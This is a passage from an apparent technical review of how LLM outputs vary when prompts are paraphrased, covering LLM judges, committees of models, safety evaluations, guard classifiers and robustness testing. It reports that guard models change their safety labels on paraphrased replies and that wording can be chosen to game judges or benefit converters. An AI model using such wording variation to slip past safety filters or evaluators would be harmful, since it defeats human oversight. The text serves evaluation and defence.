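| Is the reply specific? (yes/no) | 0.39 | 0.23–0.55 |
| Does the content match a reference? (1–5) | 0.39 | 0.23–0.54 |
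| Is the reply understandable? (yes/no) | 0.31 | 0.15–0.60 |
| How good is an open-ended answer? (1–10) | 0.28 | 0.20–0.42 |
| Is the reply of good quality? (yes/no) | 0.26 | 0.16–0.41 |

Subasic and colleagues summarise the drop as from 0.89 to 0.24, but the average over these tasks and models is 0.40. Judges did better when the criterion was concrete. Kimi-K2.5, the best model on groundedness, agreed with itself across wordings about as well as reruns of an unchanged prompt agree with each other.

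For a yes/no task, kappa converts into an average distance. If a share p of all answers is "yes", two wordings give different answers with probability

$$2p(1-p)(1-\kappa).$$

The average kappa for "interesting" is 0.39. If half of the answers are "yes", the average distance between two wordings is about 0.30. If 90% are "yes", it is only 0.11, because two judges who usually say "yes" often agree by chance, and kappa discounts chance agreement. In either case, the rerun kappa of 0.89 corresponds to a much smaller distance, at most 0.055.

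This also helps explain an apparent contradiction in the paper. Subasic and colleagues report poor kappas on yes/no tasks, yet they advise users not to bother with several prompts for these tasks, because the default prompt matches the majority 94.7% of the time. Both can be true if the answers are mostly yes or mostly no. The advice is sound for a developer who is averaging thousands of ratings and can ignore the other 5%, but not for a freelancer whose work the judge has rejected.

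The comparison with people is less certain. Ten annotators rated 650 items under the different wordings and reached a kappa of 0.80, about twice the models' average, even though each item had ratings from several people as well as several prompts. But Subasic and colleagues rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1, and if they didn't rescale the models' figures too, the gap is smaller than it looks.

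#### Which system comes out on top

Subasic and colleagues then used the judges to rank four models under five wordings. For the correctness of answers to SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, a model's rank differed between two wordings in 43.3% of comparisons. GPT-4o ranked from first to third, and a Qwen model from first to last. On dialogue data, the ranking never changed in one of the three tests, and a model's rank changed in 10% of comparisons in each of the other two.

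Rankings changed more on reading comprehension, even though judges were more consistent about correctness than about open-ended quality, probably because four good models are nearly tied on that task and a few altered marks out of 100 answers are enough to reorder them. When one model writes clearly better replies than another, even a very inconsistent judge will usually rank it first. A vendor who wants to win by choosing the judge's wording would therefore do best with a task on which the competitors are almost equal.

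The prompt's wording had little effect on how closely the ratings matched human ratings. The original prompt ranked third or fourth out of five, but its correlation with human ratings was at most 0.02 below the best. No wording was best on every dataset, so a developer can't solve the problem by finding the right one. The similarity in meaning between two wordings, as measured by software, did not predict how well their ratings agreed (correlation −0.11).

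#### Combining several wordings

The proposed remedy is to prompt the judge with all five wordings and combine its answers. The table shows the correlation with human ratings on three datasets.

| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Most common rating | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average rating | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Rating that more than half of the wordings give, if there is one | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
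| The same, but with the average when there is none | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues favour the fourth method, but it gives a rating only when more than half of the wordings agree, which happened in only about 59% of cases on tasks with more than two possible ratings. Dropping the items on which the judge is least sure makes it easier to match people, and the other methods don't have this advantage. The last row covers every item and beats the plain average on only one of three datasets, so averaging looks like the better choice for someone who needs a rating for everything.

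Using five prompts also takes five times as many calls as using one. To reduce the number of calls, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when the first answer will match the majority, so the software can skip the other four. They estimate an average of 1.99 calls per item. But they calculated this as if 69% of all items could skip the extra calls, and 69% is the share of *stable* items that the classifier recognises. On tasks with more than two ratings, only 44% of items are stable. With the published error rates, about 39% of all items would then skip the extra calls, and the average would be about 3.0 calls.

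Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare five wordings with five runs of the same prompt, so part of the gain may come from asking more often rather than from varying the wording. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that LLM judges' ratings are inconsistent across repeated runs of one prompt, and that switching off the randomness lowers their agreement with people. Repetition alone could therefore improve the judgments.

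The evidence on newer judges is limited. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o on 400 examples and conclude that the problem persists. However, they report how far the two models agree with each other, with a kappa of 0.82 on objective tasks and 0.25 on summaries. Two judges could often disagree about summaries even if rewording never changed either one's judgments.

### Opinion questions

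An opinion question has no correct answer, so a model that changes its reply after a paraphrase isn't correcting a mistake. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026), five models answered 200 such questions from several fields, each with five human-validated paraphrases. The models could answer only "yes", "no" or "neither", and the settings were deterministic, so the flip rate equals the average TV.

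DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B varied more with phrasing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was consistent with itself but disagreed with the other models more often. This disagreement doesn't make it less robust, because the requirement covers only how much a system's own answers change under paraphrase.

Alhetelah and Ahmad suggest that robustness depends more on alignment training and the design of a model's reasoning than on size. That may be right, but their five models come from five developers and also differ in age, training data and size, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these factors. The best evidence on size still comes from families such as Qwen 3, where one developer trained several sizes in a similar way.

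The "neither" option also complicates the ranking. A model trained to avoid taking sides could look very stable by answering "neither" to most questions. That might be acceptable in an automated survey, but a company using the model to screen proposals would learn from its stability only that it rarely makes a decision.

### Committees of models

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) tested whether having several models discuss a case reduces sensitivity to wording. Committees of five copies of a model, with or without assigned roles such as chair, debated 12 policy scenarios for 20 rounds. In each round, every member wrote an argument and divided its support among three options. At the end, the committee made a recommendation.

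The experiment's main strength is that it removes rerun variation completely. The researchers ran the committee on a single graphics processor, always took the most probable token and fixed every other source of randomness, so repeating a debate with the same text reproduced it exactly. They then started debates from 20 versions of the scenario: the original, ten AI rephrasings and nine formatting-only changes. They checked by hand that each version kept the same numbers, options and constraints.

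The debates still diverged, and small edits often changed the final recommendation. The effect varied a good deal between scenarios. In one that the researchers examined closely, both rephrasing and formatting changed the recommendation. Because the committee is deterministic, the worst-case TV over final decisions is 1 in any scenario where even one version changes the recommendation. The average depends on how many versions lead to each option. If 15 of the 20 led to one option and 5 to another, the average distance between pairs of versions would be 0.39.

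Shimao and colleagues use the straight-line distance between the committees' average support for the three options to track how far the debates have separated. With three options, half the sum of the absolute differences in support is between 0.71 and 0.82 times that distance. This half-sum compares the support that two committees express, much like the gap between two forecasts, and is different from the TV between their decisions, which can jump from 0 to 1 when the leading option changes.

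#### Voting and discussion

Voting alone can enlarge a small effect of wording. Suppose each of five committee members independently votes "yes" with probability 0.60 under one wording and 0.50 under another, a distance of 0.10. A majority then votes "yes" with probability 0.68 under the first wording and 0.50 under the second, so the distance between the committee's decisions is 0.18. Voting shrinks the effect when the members' probabilities are far from 0.50. If they are 0.95 and 0.85, the majority's are 0.999 and 0.973, a distance of about 0.03.

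Discussion among the members adds to this variation. When Shimao and colleagues had the members judge each case once, without seeing one another's arguments, the decision often changed less with the wording, especially in the most fragile scenarios. This is probably because a rephrased sentence changes a few words in one member's first argument, the other members respond to those words, and by the tenth round they may be discussing a different consideration.

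Another experiment supports this explanation. It ran commercial models repeatedly on an unchanged prompt at temperature 0, where outputs still vary, and measured how quickly the runs diverged. Over 17 rounds of one scenario, the distance between runs grew by a factor of about 1.5 for identical models without roles, 2.5 for identical models with roles, and 5 for a mixture of models without roles. Growth slowed in all four scenarios tested when members could see only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15.

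The one-shot comparison had exceptions, and the result does not show that committees are always worse than single models. Some scenarios may have had two nearly equal options, so that a small change would decide between them under any procedure. But an agency that adds a debate to make its decisions more stable should test whether it does, since a vote without discussion takes less compute.

### Safety and value evaluations

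The clearest evidence that a model's behaviour under one prompt would also appear under another comes from ProtectionBench, a set of 285 short emergencies in which a model must choose which of two things to attend to first. In each, a person or animal is at little risk and an object is about to be damaged. For example, a dog stands in five centimetres of water and an e-book reader has just fallen in beside it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave these prompts to nine models, four times each, in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*.

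GPT-5.6 Sol attended to the person or animal first in 31% of its answers, and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 47%. The four people who judged the same cases never did. Li and colleagues claim only that the object faces the greater physical harm, not that saving it is the morally right choice. They found their results robust to the rewrites they tested in a paraphrase check on 262 matched prompts.

By contrast, a much smaller project in mid-2026 found no pattern that held across models or evaluations. Over five days, a team reworded prompts from evaluations of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and gave them to 14 models. Some rewordings raised scores and others lowered them. In the sycophancy evaluation, though, scores tended to change more between wordings than between reruns, so the wording probably had some effect.

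#### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the amount of data. The small project used two or three original prompts per evaluation, with 20 runs of each original and four of each rewording. If a model shows a behaviour half the time, the estimated distance between 20 runs of the original and four of a rewording will average about 0.22 even when the rewording has no effect. Running each of 262 prompts four times under each of two wordings would estimate the change in the overall rate with a standard error of at most about two percentage points.

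The two tests also measure different things. An overall rate can hold steady while individual choices change in both directions, as happens with accuracy on benchmarks. A robust result for ProtectionBench as a whole therefore does not guarantee a low TV for each emergency. It is reliable evidence of whether models in general favour the dog, but predicting what a particular robot will do in a particular kitchen requires repeated runs of that case.

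The number of runs a paraphrase test needs depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the person or animal in 31% of its answers, but it made that choice at least once in four attempts on only 35% of the prompts. If every prompt had carried the same 31% chance, that figure would have been about 77%. The prompt therefore almost fixes Sol's decision, and a few runs are enough to identify it. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave both answers within four attempts on about a third of the prompts, so a paraphrase test on that model needs many more runs to separate the effect of wording from chance.

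The studies also differ in what they count as a rewording. The small project included changes of tone and sentiment, and a version that presented the request as hypothetical. Only the hypothetical version consistently raised sycophancy, mostly in weaker models. Asking about an imagined case is a different request from asking about a real one, so this change is closer to the change of story in the game experiments than to a paraphrase.

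The measured variation also depends on which outcome is recorded. In ProtectionBench, the answer names one of two actions, and the LLM judges only had to identify which. A judge of honesty or sycophancy has to interpret a whole reply, and Subasic and colleagues found that judgments of vague qualities are the least stable. Some of the noise in the small project may therefore have come from its judges.

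A model may be robust on ProtectionBench because it follows a simple rule. When Li and colleagues inserted a statement such as "people or animals before property" into a model's reasoning, the share of answers that favoured the person or animal rose by 19 to 38 percentage points, which means an average TV of at least 0.19 to 0.38. Reminders of the physical facts moved the share by at most 5.2 points. Three Qwen models had written such statements on their own, and removing them lowered the share by 10 to 15 points, but paraphrasing them did not. A model that applies this rule will reach the same decision however someone describes the dog and the water. Few evaluations of honesty or sycophancy depend on a single rule like this, so there is less reason to expect models to be as stable on them.

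## What makes a system more robust to paraphrase?

Developers can reduce the effect of wording in three main ways. They can convert each request to a standard form before the model makes a decision, query the model with several rewordings and combine its answers, or train it to treat paraphrases alike. The first two work with any existing model, while training requires access to its weights.

### Converting requests to a canonical form

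A canonical form is a standard record that a converter fills in from each request, however the request is worded. For the benefits assistant, the record might have fields for monthly income, whether that figure is before tax, and the number of children. The assistant decides from the record alone and never sees the applicant's message. Della Penna's official records for advisers' reports work this way.

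If two prompts produce the same record, they have the same output distribution, however sensitive the model would have been to the original messages. A converter that is itself a language model will sometimes produce different records, so let q be the probability that the records for two paraphrases differ. Whenever the records match, the later steps can use the same random draws and reach the same decision. The decisions then disagree with probability at most q, and since total variation distance (TV) is the smallest possible rate of disagreement,

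$$\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot\mid x),P(\cdot\mid x')\big)\le q.$$

At q = 0.03, the distance between the two wordings in the benefits example falls from 0.15 to at most 0.03, and the most an applicant can gain by choosing between them falls from £1,500 to £300.

Converting each application into a record with fixed fields can make a system more robust to paraphrase, but it can also lose relevant facts. Suppose an applicant tells an agency that she earns £900 a month before tax and that her contract ends on Friday. If the record has no field for the end date, she gets the same record as someone with a permanent job at the same pay, and no later step can distinguish them. The agency can add that field, but it cannot foresee every relevant circumstance. A free-text box would let applicants describe the circumstances it missed, but it would also let their wording influence the decision again.

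Conversion also gives people a new way to game the system. Suppose the income limit is £900, and the converter records "about £900" as £900 but "£850 to £950" as £950. If the assistant applies the limit strictly, it will always approve a claim worded the first way and always deny the same claim worded the second way. An average q of 0.03 over all claims does not protect against a claims firm that has found this pair of phrases, because q for the pair is 1. Asking applicants to check their records would catch many honest errors, but the firm would confirm whichever record suits its client.

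*Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) tested a looser kind of conversion, in which a model freely rewrote each query before answering it. The study used 100 queries with ten paraphrases each and measured how often an LLM judge preferred the model's reply to one from GPT-4. Rewriting first lowered this win rate, averaged over the wordings, from 15.4% to 6.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 12.6% to 7.4% for Mistral 7B. This shows that having a small model rewrite requests can make its replies worse, but it is little evidence about records with fixed fields, because free-text rewrites of two paraphrases can still differ.

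### Averaging over paraphrases

Instead of relying on one standard form, a system can replace the user's prompt with a randomly chosen rewrite. Let R(z | x) be the probability that the rewriter turns prompt x into z. The system's output distribution is then

$$M(\cdot\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,P(\cdot\mid z).$$

The step from rewrite to answer is the same for every user, so the data-processing inequality gives

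$$\mathrm{TV}\big(M(\cdot\mid x),M(\cdot\mid x')\big)\le \mathrm{TV}\big(R(\cdot\mid x),R(\cdot\mid x')\big).$$

The limit is lower if the model is already fairly stable. Suppose the two rewrite distributions are 0.2 apart, and the answer distributions for any two rewrites are at most 0.3 apart. Coordinated draws pick the same rewrite 80% of the time. The answer distributions can differ only in the other 20%, by at most 0.3, so the total distance is at most 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

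A canonical form is the special case in which the rewriter always chooses the same rewrite. At the other extreme, a rewriter that writes freely may never produce the same sentence from two different prompts. The distance between the rewrite distributions is then 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, although the answers may still be similar. A rewriter that chooses from a short list of standard phrasings gives a stronger guarantee, but it can leave out facts, as a canonical form can.

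Answering one random rewrite takes two model calls, one to rewrite and one to answer. Five rewrites take ten calls, or six if a single call returns all the rewrites. If the system averages the approval probabilities from several independent rewrites and then draws its decision from the average, the output distribution is still M, so the extra calls don't reduce the TV. They do make the averaged probability vary less from run to run, which matters to people who see that probability, such as users of a forecast.

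Majority voting is different because it changes the distribution. As in a committee of models, it increases the effect of wording near a tie and reduces it in clear cases. Near a tie, voting over more rewrites can increase the effect further. If a random rewrite leads to approval with probability 0.52 for one wording and 0.48 for the other, the total variation distance grows from 0.04 to about 0.07 with a vote over five rewrites and to 0.31 with a vote over 101. Averaging the probabilities is therefore better for applicants with borderline cases.

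Faghih and colleagues conclude that when a model paraphrases a question and combines its answers to the different versions, it can recover knowledge that it reaches under only some wordings. This improves accuracy, as did combining five prompts for an LLM judge. To measure robustness, a tester would have to run the whole procedure on two different wordings and compare the combined answers. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) points out that none of these methods changes the model, so its sensitivity returns as soon as a developer removes them.

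### Training with a consistency penalty

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, which is high when the model gives good answers a low probability. For a prompt x, a paraphrase x′ and a good answer y, a general loss for paraphrase robustness is

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell(x,y)+\ell(x',y)+\lambda\,D\big(P(\cdot\mid x),P(\cdot\mid x')\big),$$

where ℓ is the ordinary task loss, D is a divergence between the two output distributions, and λ sets how much the divergence counts. With λ = 0 this is data augmentation, which just adds paraphrases to the training examples. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and training reduces its average to 0.005, Pinsker's inequality ensures that the average TV is at most 0.05. That limit applies only to the pairs on which someone measured the divergence, and it doesn't cover the worst wording of each prompt.

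The task loss is needed because a model can eliminate the penalty by ignoring the question. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma-4B on 500 pairs of paraphrased yes/no questions about chest X-rays. When they used only the penalty, the model answered "Yes" to everything and its accuracy fell to chance. Training with both the penalty and the task loss reduced the number of questions with a flipped answer from 23 to 7 out of 158, and the number of correct answers from 133 to 130.

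They also report that the average shift in the log-odds of "yes" between wordings fell from 1.63 to 0.33 after training. A shift of m means a TV of at most tanh(m/4) between the two yes/no distributions, so the average TV was at most 0.39 before training and at most 0.08 afterwards.

Training on the task alone may also help. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), models scored a robot's progress from 1 to 5 under paraphrased descriptions of its goal. Qwen3-VL-8B gave both a failing and a passing score to the same robot behaviour in 15–26% of cases, depending on the kind of paraphrase. RoboReward-8B, a model trained specifically to score robots, did so in 3–11%. It was also much more accurate, and a model that correctly gives clear failures a 1 is less likely to cross into the passing range. But its developers also built the dataset that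 the test cases came from, so it may have had an advantage over the general models.

#### Safety classifiers

A guard model is a classifier that checks whether a chatbot's reply is safe. In Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, the paraphrases are of the chatbot's replies instead of the user's prompts. If a guard model gives n paraphrases of one reply the safety probabilities p₁ to pₙ, training minimises

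$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-\hat p|,$$

where p̂ is a common target. With only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", each term is exactly the TV between one paraphrase's classification and the target. By the triangle inequality, two paraphrases from the set are on average at most twice this loss apart.

The method uses no human labels, so it has no task loss to prevent a collapse, and a lot depends on the choice of p̂. When Pinneri and Louizos used the average score as the target, the models drifted towards calling everything safe, and their accuracy fell. They then made the target depend on the spread of scores:

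- If a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, the target was the 25th percentile.
- If a few scored much less safe, it was the 75th percentile.
- If the scores were roughly symmetric, it was the 40th percentile.

The table shows the results with this second kind of target. The flip rate is the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase changed the label, and accuracy is measured on a separate benchmark of human-labelled replies.

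| Guard model | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

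Most users of a guard model would see much lower flip rates than these. Each is the unweighted average of three rates, for replies that the model originally scored as confidently unsafe, ambiguous or confidently safe. For LLaMA Guard 8B before training, the three rates were 50%, 83% and 0.25%. A filter that mostly receives harmless replies would therefore flip on far fewer than 44.5% of them.

The improvement is also hard to interpret because training moves replies from one group to another. Pinneri and Louizos show how much this can matter by using temperature scaling, which divides every score's log-odds by a constant. This cannot move a score across the 0.5 threshold, so no label changes, but it cut ShieldGemma's flip rate among ambiguous replies from 50% to 3%.

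Temperature scaling can also lower the TV between scores without making the labels agree. In the paper's opening example, a guard model gives one refusal a safety score of 0.98 and another 0.41. Dividing the log-odds by 5 changes these scores to 0.69 and 0.48. The TV falls from 0.57 to 0.20, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 still accepts the first refusal and blocks the second.

#### Looking for difficult wordings inside the model

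A penalty on sampled paraphrases doesn't target the worst one, which is hard to find. Fu and Barez tried to avoid this problem with Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, which needs no written paraphrases and instead changes the numbers the model uses to represent a prompt internally. They had noticed that the paraphrases that produced the worst replies tended to be farther from the original in this internal space, although the correlation between distance and loss of quality was only 0.36.

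Their method alternates between two loops:

1. The inner loop keeps the model's weights fixed and looks for the largest internal change δ that alters the loss on the good answer by no more than a small margin.
2. The outer loop keeps δ fixed and adjusts the weights to make the good answer more likely when δ is present.

In symbols, with ℓ₀ as the loss on the good answer without the change and ℓ_δ as the loss with it, the inner loop solves

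$$\max_{\delta}\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\ell_\delta-\ell_0|\le\text{margin},$$

and the outer loop then minimises ℓ_δ over the weights. The margin is meant to keep δ from changing the prompt's meaning. But it also rules out any change that makes the model's answer much worse, so the inner loop finds the most distant "wording" that the model still handles about equally well. A wording that does real damage could be closer to the original and still be excluded.

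The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning, data augmentation and a consistency penalty. Win rates are against GPT-4, in percent, and the gap is the difference between the best and worst win rates across the wordings of a query.

| Training method | Llama 3 8B: average | Worst | Gap | Mistral 7B: average | Worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4 | 1.4 | 45.8 | 12.6 | 0.0 | 43.6 |
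| Data augmentation | 13.8 | 1.8 | 38.0 | 12.4 | 1.6 | 42.7 |
| Consistency penalty | 11.6 | 3.1 | 34.7 | 10.5 | 1.0 | 41.9 |
| Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing | 15.5 | 2.0 | 47.8 | 14.1 | 1.6 | 40.3 |

Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing slightly raised the worst win rate on both models and kept the average high, but on Llama 3 it widened the gap between the best and worst wordings. The plain consistency penalty narrowed that gap and had a higher worst win rate there, but it lowered the average. A developer who wants good replies could therefore reasonably choose a different method from one who wants equal treatment across wordings.

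The methods' worst-case win rates are probably too close to rank them. Fu and Barez report a worst win rate of 2.0% for their method on Llama 3 in the main comparison but 5.0% in a later table for the same model and benchmark, and the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was only about half a point. Each wording also received only one reply, so the best and worst of the 11 would differ by chance even if wording had no effect, and the gaps can't be converted into TV distances.

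#### Teaching a model to check its own paraphrase

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained models to follow a procedure instead of penalising divergence. The model reads a multiple-choice question, writes its own paraphrase, and checks that the same option is correct under both. For each question, Choi measured accuracy over eight orderings of the options under each of three wordings, then took the standard deviation of the three accuracies. The published score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation. The table here gives the average itself, so lower values mean more consistent results.

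| Model and subject | Spread before | Spread after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 0.220 | 0.162 | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 0.264 | 0.201 | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 0.158 | 0.138 | 69.7% | 73.5% |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.151 | 0.163 | 34.4% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 0.139 | 0.132 | 80.2% | 82.1% |
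| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 0.045 | 0.035 | 94.2% | 95.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B improved most, but Choi's benchmark contains only questions on which that model was inconsistent, so almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent on them. The other two models, which were not used to select the questions, improved much less, and Mistral became less consistent in mathematics. The trained models also received a new prompt that asked for the paraphrase. Giving the same prompt to the untrained models would show how much of the gain came from training.

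#### When wordings pull the weights in different directions

Sadrieh studied why training on many wordings may not make a model consistent. In each training step, an adjustment to each weight is computed from each wording. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings of the same example produced adjustments in opposite directions for 57% of the weights, and averaging the adjustments across wordings cancelled about a fifth of their size.

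One of his remedies, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest suggested changes, finds the majority direction for each weight, and averages only the changes that agree with it. On two small models, this roughly halved the variation in scores across wordings of the same example but somewhat lowered accuracy on one of them. This advantage disappeared on two models with 8 billion parameters, where he trained only small sets of added weights. Shuffling all the wordings into the training data gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models but did not reduce the variation.

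Sadrieh found the most disagreement in a model's early layers, which process the text first. This fits the X-ray study, where training the early layers reduced the shift in log-odds by 86%, compared with 63% for the late layers. Developers who can train only part of a model might therefore start with its early layers.

### Do the gains hold on new kinds of paraphrase?

Pinneri and Louizos tested their trained guard models on replies rewritten in four styles absent from the training data (Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate talk). They report that the gains carry over, but of the 18 flip rates (three for each of six models), 14 fell and 4 rose. Three of the four increases were among replies that the model had originally classified as safe with high confidence. For Granite Guardian 8B, this rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. After training, every model still flipped on more than half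 of the ambiguous replies.

Some of these flips may be correct, because some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. The same small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning. Of the pairs it accepted from a standard set of sentence pairs, people had rated only 64% as very similar. Stricter settings raised this share to 92%, but the judge then rejected more than 90% of the pairs that people considered similar.

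Consistency penalties also transferred poorly in a broader comparison. Sadrieh trained four models with a consistency penalty and tested them on new tasks. The penalty outperformed every other method on Llama 3.1 8B but did badly on the other three models. He concludes that it made outputs consistent only on data like the training data. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested their model on X-rays from a different dataset, though not on a new kind of paraphrase. Its flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, a smaller relative reduction than on the original dataset.

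RoParQ provides little evidence on this question because the same two models wrote its training and test paraphrases. Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing provides better evidence because it never trains on written paraphrases, so it can't overfit to one paraphraser's style. Its modest gains were all on wordings absent from training.

### Does the model still notice real changes?

Accuracy mostly held up in these experiments, except for Llama's 5.3-point drop in mathematics. But accuracy only partly tests whether a model still responds to changes that matter, because few benchmarks contain pairs of questions that differ in one relevant fact.

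Robotics offers a more direct measure. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) runs a robot with the correct instruction and with a wrong one, and calculates

$$\text{language share}=\frac{\text{success with correct instruction}-\text{success with wrong instruction}}{\text{success with correct instruction}}.$$

A robot that completes the task 80% of the time with the correct instruction and 76% with a wrong one has a language share of 0.05. It will handle paraphrases very well because it hardly uses the instruction.

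Faulty training pairs can produce this kind of insensitivity on a small scale. Pinneri and Louizos list "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in", although the paraphrase allows authorised people to enter. Before training, LLaMA Guard 8B gave the original a safety score of 0.21 and the paraphrase 0.90. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, so the model scored the two instructions more alike and classified both as unsafe. Sadanandan and Behzadan also pair "Is there evidence of mass?" with "Can you see a tumor?", although a mass on an X-ray need not be a tumour. A model that learned from many such pairs would give the same answer to both questions, even when a radiologist needed different answers.

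*Position* (2026) argues for consistency training more generally, under which models should ignore a user's background when it is irrelevant but still use it when it matters. The penalty alone can't make that distinction, because it makes the answers to any pair of prompts the developer supplies more similar. Rejected paraphrases could help. When Jeung and colleagues checked 210 candidate paraphrases of robot instructions, people marked 25 as changing the meaning. A developer could keep such pairs and train the model to answer them differently whenever the change affects the correct answer.

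## What would a workable requirement specify?

A workable requirement has to state which outputs count, which rewordings are allowed, how large a distance is acceptable and how a tester will check it. The table specifies these for the benefits assistant, which sorts claims into approvals, denials and referrals to a caseworker. The numbers are illustrative, and an agency would have to choose its own.

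| Element | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Approve, deny, refer, and "other" for missing or unreadable decisions |
| Permitted rewording | Changes of sentence order, synonyms, spelling, dialect and formality that keep the request and every stated fact the same |
| Source of ordinary wordings | 400 fact sheets based on past claims, with two people writing a message from each |
| Limit on total variation distance (TV) | ε = 0.05 |
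| Rule for ordinary wordings | At least 95% of pairs within ε, with 95% confidence |
| Runs | 59 per message, then 2,200 more per message if the decisions are not all the same |
| Rule for deliberate search | No confirmed distance above ε among 10,000 rewordings |
| Changed-fact test | 200 pairs of claims that need opposite decisions, with the right decision in at least 95% of runs of each claim |
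| Retest | After every change to the model, its instructions or its settings |

### From an acceptable gain to ε

The agency starts with the largest gain from rewording that it will accept. If G is that gain and b − a is the difference between the best and worst outcomes for the applicant, the payoff bound gives

$$\varepsilon=\frac{G}{b-a}.$$

Suppose an approval is worth £10,000, the other outcomes are worth nothing, and the agency will tolerate a gain of £500. Then ε is £500/£10,000, or 0.05. Penalties lower ε by widening the range of outcomes. If a denied applicant also had to repay a £2,500 advance, the range would be £12,500 and ε would be 0.04.

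A gain of £500 may be tolerable for one applicant, but a claims firm with 1,000 clients could gain up to £500,000. If the agency will accept a total of only £20,000, ε has to be 0.002. The required number of runs grows with the inverse square of ε, so this test would take 625 times as many runs as one at 0.05. An agency that needs such a small ε would do better to convert claims into standard records with a deterministic program. One run per message then shows whether two messages produce the same record, and the tester can use the remaining runs to try more wordings.

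### Testing the wordings that applicants use

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a test should reflect how a system's actual users phrase their requests. A tester has to estimate both how often each kind of request occurs and how a given group of users words it. He suggests learning about wording from users' past edits, naturally occurring alternatives and asking people to write requests. He warns that similarity scores alone cannot replace this evidence.

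The fact sheets in the specification follow this advice. Each one lists an applicant's income, rent, children and other circumstances, and two people from the population that claims benefits write a message from it in their own words. Neither sees the other's message, so neither copies its style. Reviewers then check that both messages contain every fact. The tester submits each pair as follows:

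1. Run each message 59 times. If all 118 decisions are the same, the pair passes.
2. Otherwise, run each message another 2,200 times. The pair passes if the upper 95% confidence limit on the distance, calculated from the new runs alone, is below 0.05.
3. The assistant passes if no more than 10 of the 400 pairs fail.

The first step works because if the distance is above 0.05, then whichever decision is most common, at least one wording leads to a different decision more than 5% of the time. The chance that 59 runs of that wording all give the most common decision is less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. Most claims should be clear enough to pass this step. The second step needs many more runs because even a claim with a 50% chance of approval under both wordings needs about 2,200 runs per wording to have a 90% chance of passing.

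The limit of 10 failures allows for mistakes in the first two steps. Each step wrongly passes at most about 5% of the pairs that exceed ε, so together they wrongly pass at most about 10%. If 5% of all pairs exceeded ε, at least 18 of the 400 would fail on average, and the chance of 10 or fewer failures would be about 3%. If 40 pairs need the second step, the whole test takes about 223,000 runs, which would cost £2,230 at a penny each.

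An overall percentage can hide failures among a small group of applicants. If people who write in a second language submit 2% of claims, all eight of their pairs could fail and the assistant would still pass. The agency should therefore repeat the test with enough fact sheets for each group it has a duty to protect.

Zhao proposes a similar rule for accepting a customer-support system, but it limits failures instead of differences between wordings. In his example, the upper 95% confidence limit on the probability of a serious failure must be below 2.5%, so an estimate of 1.8% with an upper limit of 2.9% isn't good enough. His rule would also reject an assistant that wrongly denies a claim under every wording, which a limit on TV would not. He presents the approach as a research agenda, and nobody has yet validated it as a whole.

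### Searching for the wordings that a claims firm would find

A test based on ordinary use gives little weight to rare wordings. Zhao defends this with an example from traditional software. A study of IBM products found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

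This reasoning fails when people can choose their wording. A phrase that one applicant in 10,000 uses barely affects the average distance, but a claims firm that discovers the phrase can put it in every client's application. Zhao accepts that attackers who adapt to a system don't follow its ordinary pattern of use, and recommends adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning in such cases. An agency that wants both good service and protection against gaming therefore needs a separate test for each.

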